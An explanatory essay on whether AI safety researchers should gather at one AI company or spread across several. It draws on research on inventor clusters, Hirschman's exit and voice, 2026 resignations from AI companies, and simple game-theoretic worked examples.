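The economist Enrico Moretti found in 2021 that inventors produce more patents in larger clusters. He followed about 110,000 US inventors and compared their output before and after they moved between cities. Having 10% more inventors in the same field and city raised an inventor's output by roughly 0.7%, which implies a gain of about 5% when the cluster doubles. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the camera company Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive than inventors elsewhere.

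These gains are large for a whole economy. Moretti estimated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents if its inventors were spread evenly among cities. But the gains are too small to settle where safety researchers should work. If doubling a team makes each member 5% more productive, 100 researchers gathered together do the work of 105. In the worked example, this lowers the risk from 21.0% to 20.9% when both companies matter.

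Moretti's clusters are also cities rather than companies, so safety researchers at competing companies in the San Francisco Bay Area may already get much of the benefit by living near one another. Xu noted that Google DeepMind had recently opened a safety team there, so people no longer had to leave the area to join one at the company.

Losing a leading colleague seems to do more lasting harm. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly early. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss depended more on how closely their research topics matched the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place. This suggests that researchers can benefit from a leading scientist's ideas without sharing an employer, as long as they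 can talk freely.

A 2019 follow-up study by Azoulay and two colleagues, however, found that after a leading scientist died, people who had not worked with that scientist published about 8% more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A dominant group can apparently discourage outsiders with different ideas. If most leading safety researchers worked at one company and shared its assumptions, the field might likewise miss approaches the company did not favour.

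Patents and papers are imperfect guides to safety research, and neither study measured access to computing power, which might matter more than having strong colleagues. But in the worked example, when both companies matter, an even split is still better than gathering unless researchers at the rival are less than about an eighth as productive as those at the favoured company.

### The case for staying outside

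Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than whether to join such a company at all. The alternatives include government institutes and independent groups such as METR. Xu warned that after an AI disaster short of human extinction, the public might see safety staff at the companies as "corrupted", much as climate campaigners might see someone who had joined an oil company to reduce its emissions.

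A commenter replied with three counterexamples: Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes, who had all worked at leading AI companies before taking senior positions in government institutes or non-profits. Xu answered that the warning was about how people might feel after a disaster, not how they felt at the time.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen makes the more serious charge that safety staff strengthen the companies they hope to restrain. "Looking serious about 'safety'" helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to sell. When competition intensifies, managers can order safety researchers to work on products, and the researchers must comply or lose their jobs.

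Benjamin, who works for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, disagreed. He said that working at a leading AI company could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Others replied that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about the danger, and will still use its safety team for publicity, only slightly less effectively.

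The argument about replacement is weaker than it looks, because if another applicant is available, joining adds less than a full researcher to the company. If the replacement would have been 80% as effective, a new recruit adds the remaining 20%, plus whatever the replacement does elsewhere. Ellen answered that it is a mistake to focus on individual choices. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these companies altogether, people in the field would see that working for them was controversial, and the companies would lose some of their respectability.

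Another commenter on Ellen's post thought that safety-minded people could do more good in ordinary engineering jobs than on a safety team. They might learn about projects that the safety team never sees, and colleagues might find an engineer's concerns harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's. But an engineer who improves the models also speeds up the race, which safety researchers mostly avoid doing. Ellen doubted that concern alone would change much, since engineers can believe that their company endangers humanity and still carry on working as usual.

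Researchers outside AI companies have more freedom to criticise them. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for public writing specifically about his work there. He still expected social pressure, confidential information and a busy job to limit what he said. He also considered the argument that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies, because the companies have a strong incentive to resist it. He replied that the world also needs better safety techniques, partly because a slowdown would mainly give researchers time to develop them, and that companies can support restraint by revealing evidence of danger.

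Independent researchers, however, may lack access to the most capable models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier in the open. He writes that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. But an open commons with its own frontier models might make dangerous capabilities more widely available. Outside evaluators are a cheaper alternative, and METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring system showed how much they can find when a company gives them access.

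### What happens when people leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. His examples included parents who moved their children to private schools instead of fighting to improve the public ones.

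Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a related effect in 2007 as the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs. When the fastest molecules escape from a liquid, the remaining liquid is cooler. Similarly, when a group's doubters leave, the remaining members have fewer doubts on average, and it becomes harder for the next doubter to stay. Yudkowsky was writing about cults, but the same process could make a careless AI company more careless.

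Departures can spread, and they do the most damage when the person who leaves would have stayed whatever the others did. In another example with invented numbers, ten safety researchers work at a company, and each will stay only if enough of the others do. The most demanding needs all nine others to stay, the next needs eight, and so on down to the most loyal, who needs none. If the most loyal researcher retires, the most demanding has only eight colleagues left and quits. The next then has only seven and quits too, and eventually nobody remains. If the most demanding researcher leaves first instead, everyone else stays.

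OpenAI lost many such people in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by that August. The count of about 200 safety staff in 2026 suggests that others have since joined or moved into safety work, but it doesn't show whether they are as willing to object as those who left.

Leaving can also be a way to speak out. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that his post went viral and public attention to the danger surged. Within days, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, which drew more attention to the danger. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave up his shares to leave, which made his warning more credible.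 He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. A critic who leaves and one who stays can therefore strengthen each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon also urged researchers at other AI companies to think about leaving. If many left, each resignation would probably attract less attention than the last, and the companies would keep losing critics.

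Staff who stay have been speaking up as well. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers pressing for change at their own companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence policy. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. This gives safety researchers a reason to keep several good employers in existence, because a threat to leave Anthropic is less convincing if it is the only company where they would be willing to work.

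In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people to join a leading AI company only if they could afford to leave, and suggested having enough savings to last at least six to twelve months. It also recommended staying in touch with safety researchers elsewhere, since people can adopt their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them.

Zarkesh's letter suggests that this can happen even among people who care about safety. Few people leave Anthropic, and Zarkesh recognised the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Staff justify pushing the frontier by saying that rivals would be worse, which gives them a reason to think badly of those rivals. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia of OpenAI". Two former employees may not be representative, especially since both left because of their doubts.

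### Which models of clustering apply?

Most models of clustering explain how cooperators survive when defectors earn more. Earning less than defectors is less of a problem for a well-paid safety researcher than for a careful company, so Hamilton's rule and the threshold for tit for tat are little help to a researcher choosing an employer. The network models can help a company organise its teams, but they don't show how many researchers each company needs.

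Models of competition between groups apply only if careful companies grow at the expense of careless ones. If they do, a researcher who makes Anthropic more successful might increase the number of people who work under its safety rules. But that researcher might also speed up the AI race.

Experiments on influence are more relevant to this question. In Suri and Watts' experiment, computer players programmed to always contribute had more influence when they were spread out. But unlike them, a lone safety researcher in an unfriendly company might give up.

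In experiments, a committed minority needs to be about a quarter of a group to change its convention, which seems to favour gathering. A quarter of Anthropic's workforce would be more than 1,250 people, over three times the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies. Safety researchers could reach that share in a team or a department, but not in a whole company unless many of their other colleagues joined them. The figure also applies only to conventions, not to costly precautions.

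Models of a race between companies matter most because they determine which column of the worked example applies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced company poses a danger, so researchers should join the company they expect to lead. If the company in second place can also cause a disaster, spreading out becomes more attractive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". By Xu's reasoning, that would be an argument for a strong safety team at Anthropic.

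When a safety-minded researcher moves to a company that already has many others, assortment can rise among researchers but fall among companies. Suppose three companies with 300 employees each have 90 safety researchers in total, and a company behaves carefully if it has at least 30.

| | All 90 at one company | 30 at each company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers among a safety researcher's colleagues | 30% | 10% |
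| Careful companies | 1 | 3 |
| Careful companies among a careful company's rivals | None | All |

Gathering gives the researchers like-minded colleagues but leaves their company with only careless rivals, which is the worst position for a careful company in the race models. Spreading out leaves each researcher with fewer allies at work but gives every careful company careful rivals. However, if a company needed 31 safety researchers to be careful instead of 30, spreading them evenly would leave no careful companies.

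Contact between companies can reduce this conflict. In the network models, groups that do badly on their own can sustain cooperation once a few links or brokers connect them. Safety researchers at rival companies could provide such links by comparing test results and explaining their employers' intentions to one another, within the limits of confidentiality and competition law. Independent evaluators and government institutes are also well suited to be brokers, because they deal with several companies and compete with none.

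A concentrated group can damage these links if it becomes hostile to outsiders. In the letter, quoted in part in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh writes that a company can't easily lead by example once it has "alienated the people you are trying to influence". Zarkesh contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a common measure for slowing down. OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same, though Zarkesh notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from such a measure.

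Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a more formal link, a joint body for AI safety standards that they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would operate without government oversight, so much would depend on the people the companies sent to it. Each company would need safety researchers who understood its models and whom the other companies trusted. A company that had lost all of its best safety researchers to a rival would have few such people to send.
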